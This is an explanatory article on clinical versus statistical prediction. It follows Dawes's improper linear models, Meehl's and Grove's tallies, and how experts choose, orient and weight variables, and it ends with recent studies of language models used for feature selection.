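# What human judgement adds once a simple model of the decision exists

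## How human judges and formulas are compared

Research on clinical versus statistical prediction, mostly within psychology, compares two ways of predicting an outcome from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts and makes a judgement. The name comes from clinical psychology, but researchers also apply it to parole boards, admissions committees and loan officers. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a number, and the same facts always give the same number. The rule is often very simple, such as a sum of three scores. Comparisons go back to 1928, and in the great majority of them the rule has predicted about as well as the experts or better. Anyone who has or could build such a rule must then decide what work remains for the expert.

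### The Oregon admissions case

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a small comparison from his own university. The psychology department at Oregon had admitted 111 graduate students in the sample between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated these students on a scale from 1, for a student who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for an outstanding student. The question was how well these ratings could have been predicted from the application files.

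The admissions committee's average rating of the applicants it chose correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of them. Dawes fitted a formula to three entries in the files, which were the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, the undergraduate grade average, and a six-step index of how selective the applicant's college was. Its predictions correlated .38 with the faculty ratings. When he weighted the three entries equally instead, the correlation was .48. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in the faculty ratings that the prediction accounts for. None of the three predicts well, since that share is about 4 percent for the committee, 14 percent for the fitted formula and 23 percent for the equal weights.

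In this example, the committee is the judge, the literature's term for the person, usually an expert, who makes the prediction or decision. A GRE score is a variable, a recorded fact about a case that helps predict the outcome (psychologists also write "cue" or "predictor"). The outcome is the faculty rating, which older papers would call the "criterion". Each variable has an orientation. A higher GRE score points to a higher faculty rating, whereas more failed courses would point to a lower one. Validity is the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes, which was .19 for the committee.

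Both of Dawes's formulas are linear models, that is, weighted sums:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are a student's standardised values on the three variables. Each is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, since raw test points and grade points have no common unit. In a proper linear model, a statistician computes the weights w that make the sum most closely fit the known outcomes of past cases. An improper linear model gets its weights in some other way. They may be equal, drawn at random, or derived from a judge's past decisions.

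Weights fitted to one group of students also fit chance patterns in that group, which inflates their apparent accuracy. The best possible weights for the Oregon sample gave a correlation of .54 within that sample. When Dawes took the weights from half of the sample and cross-validated them, the correlation was .38. Cross-validation measures a model's accuracy on cases that were not used to fit it. The equal weights were not fitted to the faculty ratings, so their correlation was not inflated in this way.

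The committee's figure is much less certain than the other two. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the comparison. With so few cases, a correlation of .19 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −.24 to .56, which includes both formulas' results. The committee was probably also at a disadvantage because it had already admitted everyone in the sample. These students differed less on its rating than the whole pool of applicants did, and a narrower spread usually lowers a correlation. Dawes describes this restriction of range as a general problem in studies of selection. The Oregon figures alone would settle little, but they matter because so many other comparisons had the same result.

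### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the subject its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe his question as how to combine a given set of facts about a person into a prediction. The facts may include interview ratings and nurses' notes as well as test scores. The dispute is about how to combine these facts, not how to collect them or whether experts are any good in general.

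In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 variables came from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some were fairly objective, such as the duration of the psychosis, but others required a psychiatrist to decide whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman also set the weights by judgement, based on the importance earlier studies had given each variable. Human judgement therefore went into every part of the scale except the final addition. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52 percent for the psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a conference before treatment. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the comparison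 favoured the staff, because a staff meeting also assessed the outcomes.

Adding the scores together is the hard part for a judge, though it may look easy. Dawes asks the reader to compare an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in the other, but few know by how much. Viable applicants at the time ranged from about 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. The first applicant leads by a little under a quarter of the range on the test and trails by two fifths of the range on grades, so an equal weighting favours the second. This calculation takes a minute on paper, but a committee member with a pile of folders would have to do it mentally, and in the same way for every applicant.

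A fair comparison of how well judges and formulas combine information gives both the same recorded information. Otherwise a difference in accuracy might come from what one side knew. Researchers often gave the judges more. In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with an interest inventory, a personality inventory, further test scores, a preliminary interviewer's notes, an eight-page form about such things as hobbies, siblings and books in the home, and their own interview with the student. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, and men's less well.

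In the large tally that Grove and Meehl report, the judges had more information than the formula in a majority of the studies and never had less. This bias in the judges' favour casts doubt on results in which the judge did better and strengthens those in which the judge did no better. But comparing overall accuracy measures only the net effect of the judge's extra information and the judge's way of combining it, and cannot separate the two. Sarbin's counsellors, for example, may have learnt something useful in their interviews and then lost the benefit when they combined it with everything else.

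### The tallies

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess used 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime, age and the number of earlier offences, and counted those present for each parolee that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly more accurate than the count in predicting success on parole but much less accurate in predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided.

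By 1954 Meehl had about 20 such studies to review. By his count, the formula did as well as the judges or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl say he should have scored that one as a tie, because it rested on inflated test statistics. Jack Sawyer reviewed a larger literature in 1966 and found that it also favoured formulas, even where the judge had seen the formula's prediction before making his own. Grove and Meehl estimate that the formula was significantly better in about three fifths of the studies from this period and that the two methods were about equal in the rest.

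A much larger tally is the meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that William Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. Grove left out studies in which the judges could decline to predict difficult cases but the formula had to predict every case. For each remaining study, he took the median difference in accuracy and counted it for one side only if it was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60 percent against 50 or a correlation of .57 against .50. By this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies (47 percent), the judges did better in 8 (6 percent), and the other 64 were roughly ties.

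Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but the eight exceptions had no subject or profession in common. They thought the exceptions were most likely due to chance together with the judges' extra information. Experience and years of training also made little difference to the results. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because a formula usually costs less, which is a good argument where that is true. But using the expert in a tie loses no accuracy, and the saving may be small where someone must examine the patient anyway.

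Later reviews covered narrower fields. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues collected 67 studies of mental health practitioners from a span of 56 years. Across the 92 effect sizes they derived, the statistical methods were on the whole somewhat more accurate. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared judges and formulas in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information given to the judges and the formulas as closely as the studies allowed, and excluded formulas whose variables a researcher had picked after seeing which ones worked. The average validities were as follows:

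| Outcome | Formula | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The gap for job performance is large in practical terms. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires three applicants in ten, combining the data by judgement loses a quarter of the selection procedure's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires. The formulas' advantage is less certain for the other outcomes. It disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction, which estimates how well weights fitted to one sample would predict in another. The judges' result in the last row, which mixes faculty evaluations, examination results and degree completion, is based on only 161 students, including 23 of Dawes's Oregon students.

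The judges had the higher correlation before any correction in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample, from a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of .74, compared with .54 for the formula. The faculty also had a measure of achievement that the formula left out.

These averages hide a difficulty in scoring medical diagnoses. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compares such rules with doctors' own judgement and tentatively attributes the differences to different thresholds for how probable a disease must be before the doctor or the rule calls a case positive. A lower threshold means fewer missed diagnoses but more false alarms. Which method is preferable for a given condition therefore depends on the harm each kind of error does, which a single accuracy figure does not measure.

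### Holt's objections and some others

The psychologist Robert Holt was the best-known critic of this literature. Dawes reports that in 1970 Holt criticized details of several of the studies, arguing in effect that the comparisons were unfair. Dawes replies that he could find no study in which judges did better than a formula when both used the same recorded variables. This is a strong reply to complaints about particular studies, because different studies have different flaws, which are unlikely to all put the judge at a disadvantage. It is weaker against a flaw that the studies share, which is that a comparison limited to recorded variables can't measure an expert's skill at noticing what nobody has written down. However, the judges in most of Grove's studies did have further information, and they still rarely did better than the formula.

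Other critics suspected that researchers had tested the wrong judges, or that averaging over many judges hides a few outstanding ones. Dawes points to a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to try to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones. Five of them did better than an equally weighted sum of the scores, and none did better than the fitted model. Critics may still reply that better judges exist, or that the results would change for outcomes more distant and important than grades or diagnoses. Dawes calls this arguing from a vacuum, and notes that its proponents had had 25 years to produce an example.

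Remus and Jenicke raised a more technical objection in 1978. They argued that correlation is the wrong measure because it ignores the consequences of mistakes. Dawes replies that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places, for example, wants the best applicants who will come, and needs only a good ranking to choose them. This seems right for admissions but is less convincing for diagnosis, where nobody fixes the number of positive cases in advance. A doctor with a perfect ranking of patients would still have to decide how high a patient must rank to be diagnosed.

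Holt also suggested that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgement compared with understanding. Dawes grants that the two differ, but says that few people would accept an understanding that brought no ability to predict. This reply is partly right. A therapist who claims to understand a patient, but predicts the patient's behaviour less well than a sum of test scores, needs other evidence for the claim. But people also use understanding for other purposes, such as choosing what to say in a session or seeing that the clinic is trying to predict the wrong thing. Predictive accuracy doesn't measure how well they do these things, so Holt's objection still holds as a point about what the clinician's job includes.

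### What is left for the judge

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan concluded in 1974 that the whole trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know ...". The adding needs no expert, but Dawes insists that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. He thinks people are good at picking out the right variables and at coding them so that a higher value of each goes with a higher outcome, but bad at integrating them. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, similarly value clinicians as a source of information that frequency tables cannot supply, and would have a mechanical rule combine it. According to Ægisdóttir and colleagues, a clinician's impression can itself become a rating and go into the formula.

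However, the tallies are not enough to support the 1974 conclusion as a summary of what judges can contribute. They compare judges' complete predictions with those of formulas, and a judge who predicts worse overall may still know something that would improve the formula.

An expert's knowledge could enter the decision in several places. The expert can name the variables that belong in the formula and say whether more of each is a good or a bad sign. Some variables, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, become numbers only after a person has rated them. The expert might also set the weights, either directly or through a model that a researcher fits to the expert's past judgements. An experienced judge may recognise combinations of facts whose joint meaning a plain sum misses. The judge may also notice an exception, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, a rare fact that is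 absent from the formula but decides the case by itself. Finally, somebody has to choose the goal, because fitting a formula cannot settle whether a department ought to want the students whom its own faculty will rate highly.

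## Choosing, orienting and rating the variables

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes limited the human judge's role in prediction to choosing the variables. In 1979, Dawes compared this skill to that of a chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at.

A physician once asked Dawes whether one of his simple formulas could predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting, and found colleagues with suitable records. In a Missouri sample, one partner in each of 42 couples had kept count of both. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Among 27 people at Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with ratings of marital happiness, although neither rate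 alone was a statistically significant predictor.

The formula for marital happiness subtracts one count from another, without fitted weights. It works because of the choice of what to count and which count to subtract. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes the expertise in such models as "smuggled into the choice of variables". He points out that a model of marital happiness based on average monthly rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but would predict poorly.

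### When a plain sum is good enough

Adding the variables works best when they are conditionally monotone, which means that as each variable rises, the outcome always changes in the same direction, whatever the values of the other variables. Dawes gives examples from the personality test in Goldberg's study of neurotic and psychotic patients. However a patient scores on the rest of the test, a higher score on its schizophrenia scale makes psychosis more likely, and a higher score on its depression scale makes it less likely.

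A sum can work even if each point doesn't count equally, as long as extra points never count against anyone. Another 50 points on the GRE, for example, may matter less to an applicant who already has 750 than to one who has 500. But if a drug helps patients with one diagnosis and harms those with another, no single weight on the dose is right for both groups.

Under this condition, a sum may misjudge how much a variable changes the outcome, but not the direction of the change. Cases that are high on most of the variables get a high sum and also tend to have a high outcome. In a laboratory experiment published in 1961, Yntema and Torgerson drew ellipses and gave each one a value by the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Although the formula consists entirely of products, an equally weighted sum of the three dimensions correlated .97 with the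 values. Dawes and Len Rorer also simulated other conditionally monotone rules on a computer and found that linear approximations fitted them closely.

Measurement error also favours a weighted sum. Suppose that students succeed only if their true ability exceeds some minimum in both mathematics and writing. On a chart of true abilities, the successful students fill a rectangle. A weighted sum separates cases by a straight line, so it fits the rectangle's corner badly. But test scores are noisy. A student who scores just below the minimum in writing may have a true ability above it, and is more likely to succeed with a very high mathematics score than with a marginal one. The best boundary on a chart of scores is therefore a curve, and Dawes and Mark Gold showed that it approaches a straight line as the noise grows.

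Experts can also code a variable so that its direction is clear. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *Hasenclever Index for Hodgkin's Disease* describes a prognostic score that counts how many of seven adverse factors a patient has at diagnosis. Two of the factors are serum albumin below 40 and haemoglobin below 105, both in grams per litre. Each cut-off turns a measurement into a yes or a no, and yes always means a worse outlook. A plain count is reasonable because the seven factors have similar independent effects.

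### What each choice is worth

Dawes gives a formula in a footnote that makes it possible to put rough numbers on the value of choosing and orienting variables well. For m standardised variables with equal weights, the correlation R between their sum and the outcome is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / √(m + m(m − 1)r̄)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the validities of the individual variables, and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of variables. The numerator is the covariance of the sum with the outcome, and the expression under the root is the variance of the sum. Each variable adds 1 to that variance, and each pair adds twice its correlation, because variables that rise and fall together spread the sum out more.

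In an invented example, three variables each have a validity of .3 and correlate .2 with one another. The validities add up to .9 and the variance of their sum is 3 + 6 × .2 = 4.2, so R = .9/√4.2 = .44. This is the author's arithmetic, not a finding. The table shows how R changes if the expert chooses differently.

| Variables in the sum | R |
|---|---|
| The three variables, all with the right sign | .44 |
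| The same three, one with its sign reversed | .19 |
| Only two of them | .39 |
| All three, and a fourth that is unrelated to everything | .39 |
| All three, and ten that are unrelated to everything | .24 |
| All three, and a fourth that is just as good | .47 |

Reversing a variable's sign does by far more damage than the other single mistakes. The validities then add up to only .3. The variance also falls, to 2.6, but the sum still predicts less well than any one of the three variables would if correctly oriented. Adding a useless variable leaves the numerator at .9 and raises the variance by 1, which weakens prediction about as much as leaving out a good variable.

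Dawes ended his 1972 paper with a plan to study how weak or redundant a variable must be before adding it with equal weight does harm. By the formula, a fourth variable unrelated to the other three in the example improves the sum if its validity is above about .10. If it correlates .2 with each of them, its validity must be above about .21, because part of what it measures is already in the sum.

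Commenters on *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's article, disagreed about how much the selection of variables matters. One argued that a large number of irrelevant variables would still leave the signal intact because, with random signs, they cancel out on average, though he granted that they add variance. Judging by the formula, the added variance matters more, because the irrelevant variables don't cancel within any single case. With a hundred of them, R in the example falls to .09.

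### Experts as measuring instruments

In his 1966 review, Jack Sawyer found that the best method on the whole was to collect information through both human judgement and fixed procedures, and to combine all of it by formula. He concluded that clinicians might contribute most by recording their judgements in a form that a formula could use.

In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. The doctors coded a set of features in each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had correlations of almost zero with how long the patients survived, and some of the correlations had the wrong sign. But the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression.

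The contrast is a little unfair to the doctors, because they rated severity, which is not quite the same as survival time, while the regression's weights were fitted to survival times. Dawes also gives no figure for how well the regression predicted. But codings with no information about survival could not have predicted it in new patients, whatever the weights. If the regression's success was more than a chance fit to the sample, the doctors had seen something relevant in the tissue that their overall ratings did not reflect.

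Employment interviews provide broader evidence. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on scales the employer set beforehand. In a 2022 review, Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews have an average validity of .42 for job performance, compared with .19 for unstructured ones. Structure changes the questions as well as the scoring, so this difference does not isolate the benefit of rating each quality separately. More direct evidence comes from hiring assessors, whose ratings, when simply added up, have predicted better than their overall verdicts.

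Ratings can also help when there are no outcomes to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet because, it said, the bullet too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that such bullets were just outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support, so policymakers were in effect judging ballistics while the experts were judging policy.

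Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, whose 1976 account Dawes summarises, separated the two questions. They first asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and arrived at three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. The ratings for the two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, since both depend on penetration, whereas stopping effectiveness depends on the width of the entry wound. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them than either the standard bullet or the one the department had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

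The weights could affect only which of eight bullets was chosen because, as Dawes points out, every other bullet was clearly inferior to at least one alternative. The choice of dimensions also affected the weighting. The two harm dimensions were nearly identical, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping effectiveness. The case is weaker evidence about prediction than Einhorn's, because its success rests on the experts' ratings and the parties' agreement, not on what happened in later shootings.

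### How the choices go wrong

Experts sometimes overlook a variable because their theories lead them to look for something else. Harford retells a story from Dawes's time on a psychiatric ward in the late 1950s. A patient believed that he was growing breasts. The psychiatrists treated this as a delusion and suspected that the recent death of a parent had caused it. Six weeks later, someone asked him to take off his shirt. He was growing breasts because of a genetic condition.

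Omission is a problem even when the experts look carefully. Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982), in *Hodgkins-Disease*, studied 659 patients at Stanford and found that several features of the tissue correlated with relapse-free survival, but age, stage and treatment were more important when they analysed everything together. A formula that uses only the biopsy leaves these out, however well the pathologist codes it. An omitted variable shows up as a pattern in the errors, for example if most of the patients who die sooner than predicted are old. But nobody will see that pattern until someone suspects age, or at least reads the files of the patients with the largest prediction errors.

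A variable in the formula may also contribute nothing because its relation to the outcome changes direction. For example, very high and very low body temperatures are both bad signs in a hospital patient. Suppose that temperatures follow a normal distribution and that risk rises with the square of the distance from the average. Temperature would then have a correlation of exactly zero with risk, while distance from the average would have a correlation of .94. (This is again the author's arithmetic, not clinical data.) A plot of the outcome against the variable would show the problem, but the correlation would not. Dawes thought that variables with a single peak are easy to recode in "units of worth or predictability". This is true if someone knows where the peak is or has enough cases to find it.

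When one person rates several qualities, a general impression may influence all the ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect. An interviewer who likes a candidate, for example, may give her higher ratings for knowledge, judgement and reliability. This raises the average correlation between the ratings. If it rises from .2 to .8 in the earlier example and the validities stay at .3, R falls from .44 to .32, so three ratings predict hardly better than one. High correlations between one person's ratings suggest a halo effect but don't prove it, because the qualities may really be correlated. If the correlations drop when a different person rates each quality, a halo effect is the more likely explanation.

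The problem is worse if the same impression also affects the outcome. A supervisor who hired an employee and later grades her work may partly be grading his own first impression, so his ratings will look highly valid. Something similar may have happened in one replication of the marriage formula, which found a correlation of .81 with happiness among 28 couples. The participants rated their happiness after counting the lovemaking and the arguments, and one decided to get a divorce after comparing the totals. Dawes suspects that counting first explains the high correlation.

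People also tend to predict whatever they can measure. Dawes had faculty ratings and first-year grades, but he wanted to predict what he called "professional self-actualization", which is not precisely defined and would take at least 20 years to observe. He thought it probably depends on intelligence, past accomplishments and the "ability to snow one's colleagues". That last ability may well improve faculty ratings too, so a formula fitted to the ratings could give it too much weight and still do well in cross-validation. Accuracy figures can't reveal this mistake, because they are calculated against the convenient outcome instead of the real one. Dawes suggests instead using an improper linear model, with variables that experts expect to correlate with the real outcome. This avoids fitting the formula to the wrong outcome, but there is then no direct way to check whether the experts chose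 well.

### Choosing variables by statistics

Given enough cases, a computer can search through variables that no expert has singled out. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, a large American survey that has followed children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, has provided a severe test of this. In 2017, researchers competed in the Fragile Families Challenge to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as grades and material hardship, from data the survey had collected by age 9. All 160 submitted models predicted poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* that the best models were only modestly better than an expert-designed linear regression on four variables.

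Cantrell and colleagues then automated the whole search. For each of 484 outcomes, their programs chose from more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models. They measured accuracy by cross-validated R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than guessing the average. The median R² was .03. For comparison, they ran a regression on only the variable with the strongest linear association with the outcome. The full search improved on this by .01 at the median, and by .06 even among the tenth of outcomes it predicted best. The single-variable regression did better for 31 percent of the outcomes. These results are preliminary and come from half the sample, because the researchers have kept the other half for a later check.

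Height at age 15 was an exception. The best single variable, the child's sex, gave an R² of .33, and the full procedure reached .62. The researchers then picked one more variable by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, which together with sex also gave .62. Ordinary knowledge of how children grow had worked as well as thousands of models, although the automatic procedure reached the same R² without that knowledge.

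Other attempts to bring human knowledge into the Challenge had mixed results. One team asked experts and laypeople which variables were important for each outcome, but using their answers did not obviously help. Another team's manual selection improved most of its ten best automatic models, but not the best one. In *Variable Selection and Parameter Tuning for BART Modeling*, Carnegie and Wu found that the choice of variable-selection method made little difference to their predictions. So little of each outcome was predictable that no method could improve predictions much.

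Experts are still needed. They designed the survey and chose variables they thought worth measuring. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government registry did, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A search of a registry's variables cannot select people's intentions if the registry doesn't record them.

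Experts also matter more when there are few cases. Suppose that 15,000 variables are all unrelated to the outcome and to one another. By the author's rough calculation, the strongest correlation with the outcome will still be nearly .4 in a sample of 100 cases, compared with about .09 in a sample of 2,000. A variable's orientation is easier to learn from data. A variable with a true validity of .3 will show the wrong sign about one time in ten in a sample of 20, but only about one time in a thousand in a sample of 100. An organisation with records of a few dozen past cases should therefore probably trust an expert's short list of variables over a search through everything in its files.

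### Models that find or propose variables

A neural network that takes in images or text does not need a list of variables. A network trained on biopsy images and survival times computes its own features from the pixels, possibly including some that no pathologist has named. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the retina, and it predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of .97. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eye specialists do not normally read a patient's sex from the retina, so expert coding can evidently miss information even in material that experts examine every day. However, the training photographs came from more than 280,000 patients, and people still chose the images and the outcome. Such a network may also rely on something that will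 not hold elsewhere, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and only someone who knows where the images came from would suspect this.

Language models are closer to the expert in Dawes's account, because they can use a variable's name to estimate whether it matters before anyone has looked at the outcomes. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) tested this in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, using six data sets on subjects such as income, student performance and house prices. The language models received only variable names and summary statistics, while the statistical methods also used the outcomes. The researchers then gave the variables each method had selected to the same type of prediction model. The statistical methods included LASSO, a regression that sets weak weights to zero, and mRMR, which looks for variables that are related to the outcome but not to one another.

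| Selection by | Mean AUC (three data sets with categories to predict) | Mean R² (three with numbers to predict) | Variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | .909 | .701 | 100% |
| LASSO | .910 | .620 | 67% |
| mRMR | .889 | .692 | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .878 | .682 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .819 | .571 | 30% |

Keeping every variable worked about as well as any selection, which suggests that the useless ones had little effect on the model's predictions. The smaller language model, Qwen, did worst, but it also kept the fewest variables. To make the comparison fairer, Memar and colleagues limited the statistical methods to about a third of the variables and fitted them only on the training cases. These methods still had a mean AUC of .87 to .89, compared with .80 for a version of Qwen trained for the task.

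In a second experiment, Qwen chose the same number of variables under their real names, under meaningless labels, and under names the researchers had shuffled between columns. With meaningless labels, the mean R² fell from .56 to .36, although the mean AUC fell only from .775 to .759. With shuffled names, the R² for house prices fell from .89 to .54, because the model chose plausible names that now belonged to the wrong columns. The names evidently gave it some of the prior knowledge an expert would bring, but its choices depended on the names being accurate. The study had no human experts for comparison. Both language models date from 2024, and the larger one did much better than the smaller, so newer models may well narrow the gap.

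*SurroPilot* (2026) compares newer models with experts on data from a clinical trial. GPT-5.4-nano selected 91 percent of the background variables that experts had chosen, and the larger GPT-5.4 selected 88 percent. The agreement is impressive, but these percentages don't account for any extra variables the models chose, and they don't show that either list predicts well.

Combining a language model's suggestions with the data looks more promising than relying on the suggestions alone. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a language model rated the usefulness of each variable from 1 to 5, and statistical selection methods used these ratings as starting assumptions. The ratings improved one method in four of five subsets of the data. They also led another method to include the amount of red blood cells transfused during surgery, an important variable that it left out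 when run without them. The approach was particularly effective where data were scarce, which is where an expert's knowledge should also help most.

*Causal discovery identifies pathways linking physical activity to dementia risk* (2026) used four language models to score variables from UK Biobank, a large British health database, for relevance, but left the final check to people. The researchers evaluated the top 100 variables by hand, then added any missing established risk factors for dementia, such as hearing impairment and past brain injury.

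## Setting the weights

After choosing and orienting the variables, someone has to decide how much each should count. An expert can state the weights. The designer of the formula can also make them all equal, or draw them at random while keeping the signs right. Random weights are useful for experiments, though not for actual admissions decisions, because they contain no knowledge except the direction of each variable. If there are enough past cases with known outcomes, a statistician can fit the weights to them.

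An expert's stated weights need a common unit. An admissions officer who says that test scores matter twice as much as grades has not specified how a point on one scale compares with a point on the other. It is clearer to ask how many grade points would make up for 100 fewer points on the GRE. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, suggest letting judges enter their own weights into a formula, which would apply them consistently to every candidate. They expect this to improve prediction but did not test it, and they note that even experts can lack insight into how they weigh information.

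Equal weights require no such questions. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives what amounts to a recipe for a unit-weighted score:

1. Orient each variable by reversing its sign if higher values point to a lower outcome. Discard any variable whose direction is unclear.
2. Standardise each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Add up the results.

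Dawes calls it nonsensical to add variables such as GRE scores and grades without standardising them. In his example, one applicant has a GRE score of 750 and grades of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Their raw totals are 753.3 and 683.7, so grades have almost no effect. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of .25. The first applicant's standardised values are then 1.33 and −.80, a total of .53. The second's are .40 and .80, a total of 1.20, which puts the second applicant ahead. The averages and standard deviations should come from a fixed group, such as the last three years' applicants. Otherwise an applicant's score will depend on who else applied that month.

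### The random-weight experiment

In 1971 Dawes believed that a linear model of a judge predicts better than the judge because it keeps the judge's valid principles and leaves out the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom. Another possibility was that any linear model would do better than the judges if its weights had the right signs, whatever their sizes. Dawes recalled in 1972 that this idea had seemed too absurd to check. He eventually asked a research assistant to test it when he had nothing better for the assistant to do.

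Dawes and his colleagues had already set the sign of each variable so that it was expected to have a positive relationship to the outcome. For each variable, the assistant drew a random number from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the weight. He built 10,000 such models for each data set, each applying the same weights to every case, and averaged their validities. Dawes wrote, "The results surprised hell out of me." Weights from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results.

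Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the experiment in 1974. Their five comparisons were as follows:

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
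| Illinois grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The figures for judges, their models and random weights are averages. A model of the judge takes its weights from the judge's past predictions. The first row covers the 29 clinical psychologists in Goldberg's study and 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 personality test scores. For the next two rows, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon used ten variables, including aptitude scores, college grades and peer ratings, to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at Illinois. The last two rows are the Oregon admissions comparison and Yntema and Torgerson's ellipse experiment.

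Random weights did better than the average judge in four comparisons and tied in the fifth. Equal weights did better than the judges in all five, and better than cross-validated fitted weights in three. Dawes attributed the fitted weights' poor performance to too few cases per variable, and said that in practice he would have fitted fewer variables.

The table contains less independent evidence than its five rows suggest. Two rows use the same 90 students, and the experimenters calculated the ellipses' values from a formula. The random-weight figures are averages over 10,000 models, so a department that drew one set of weights might do noticeably better or worse. Even so, weights with no information about relative importance did remarkably well.

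### Why the weights matter so little

Dawes's explanation is what von Winterfeldt and Edwards called a flat maximum, meaning that accuracy is highest at the best weights but falls slowly around them. With a single standardised variable that correlates r with the outcome, the best weight is r, and the mean squared error is 1 − r². A weight that is off by c raises the error to 1 − r² + c². If r is .71, a weight that is off by .3 is wrong by over 40 percent, but it increases the error by less than a fifth, from .50 to .59.

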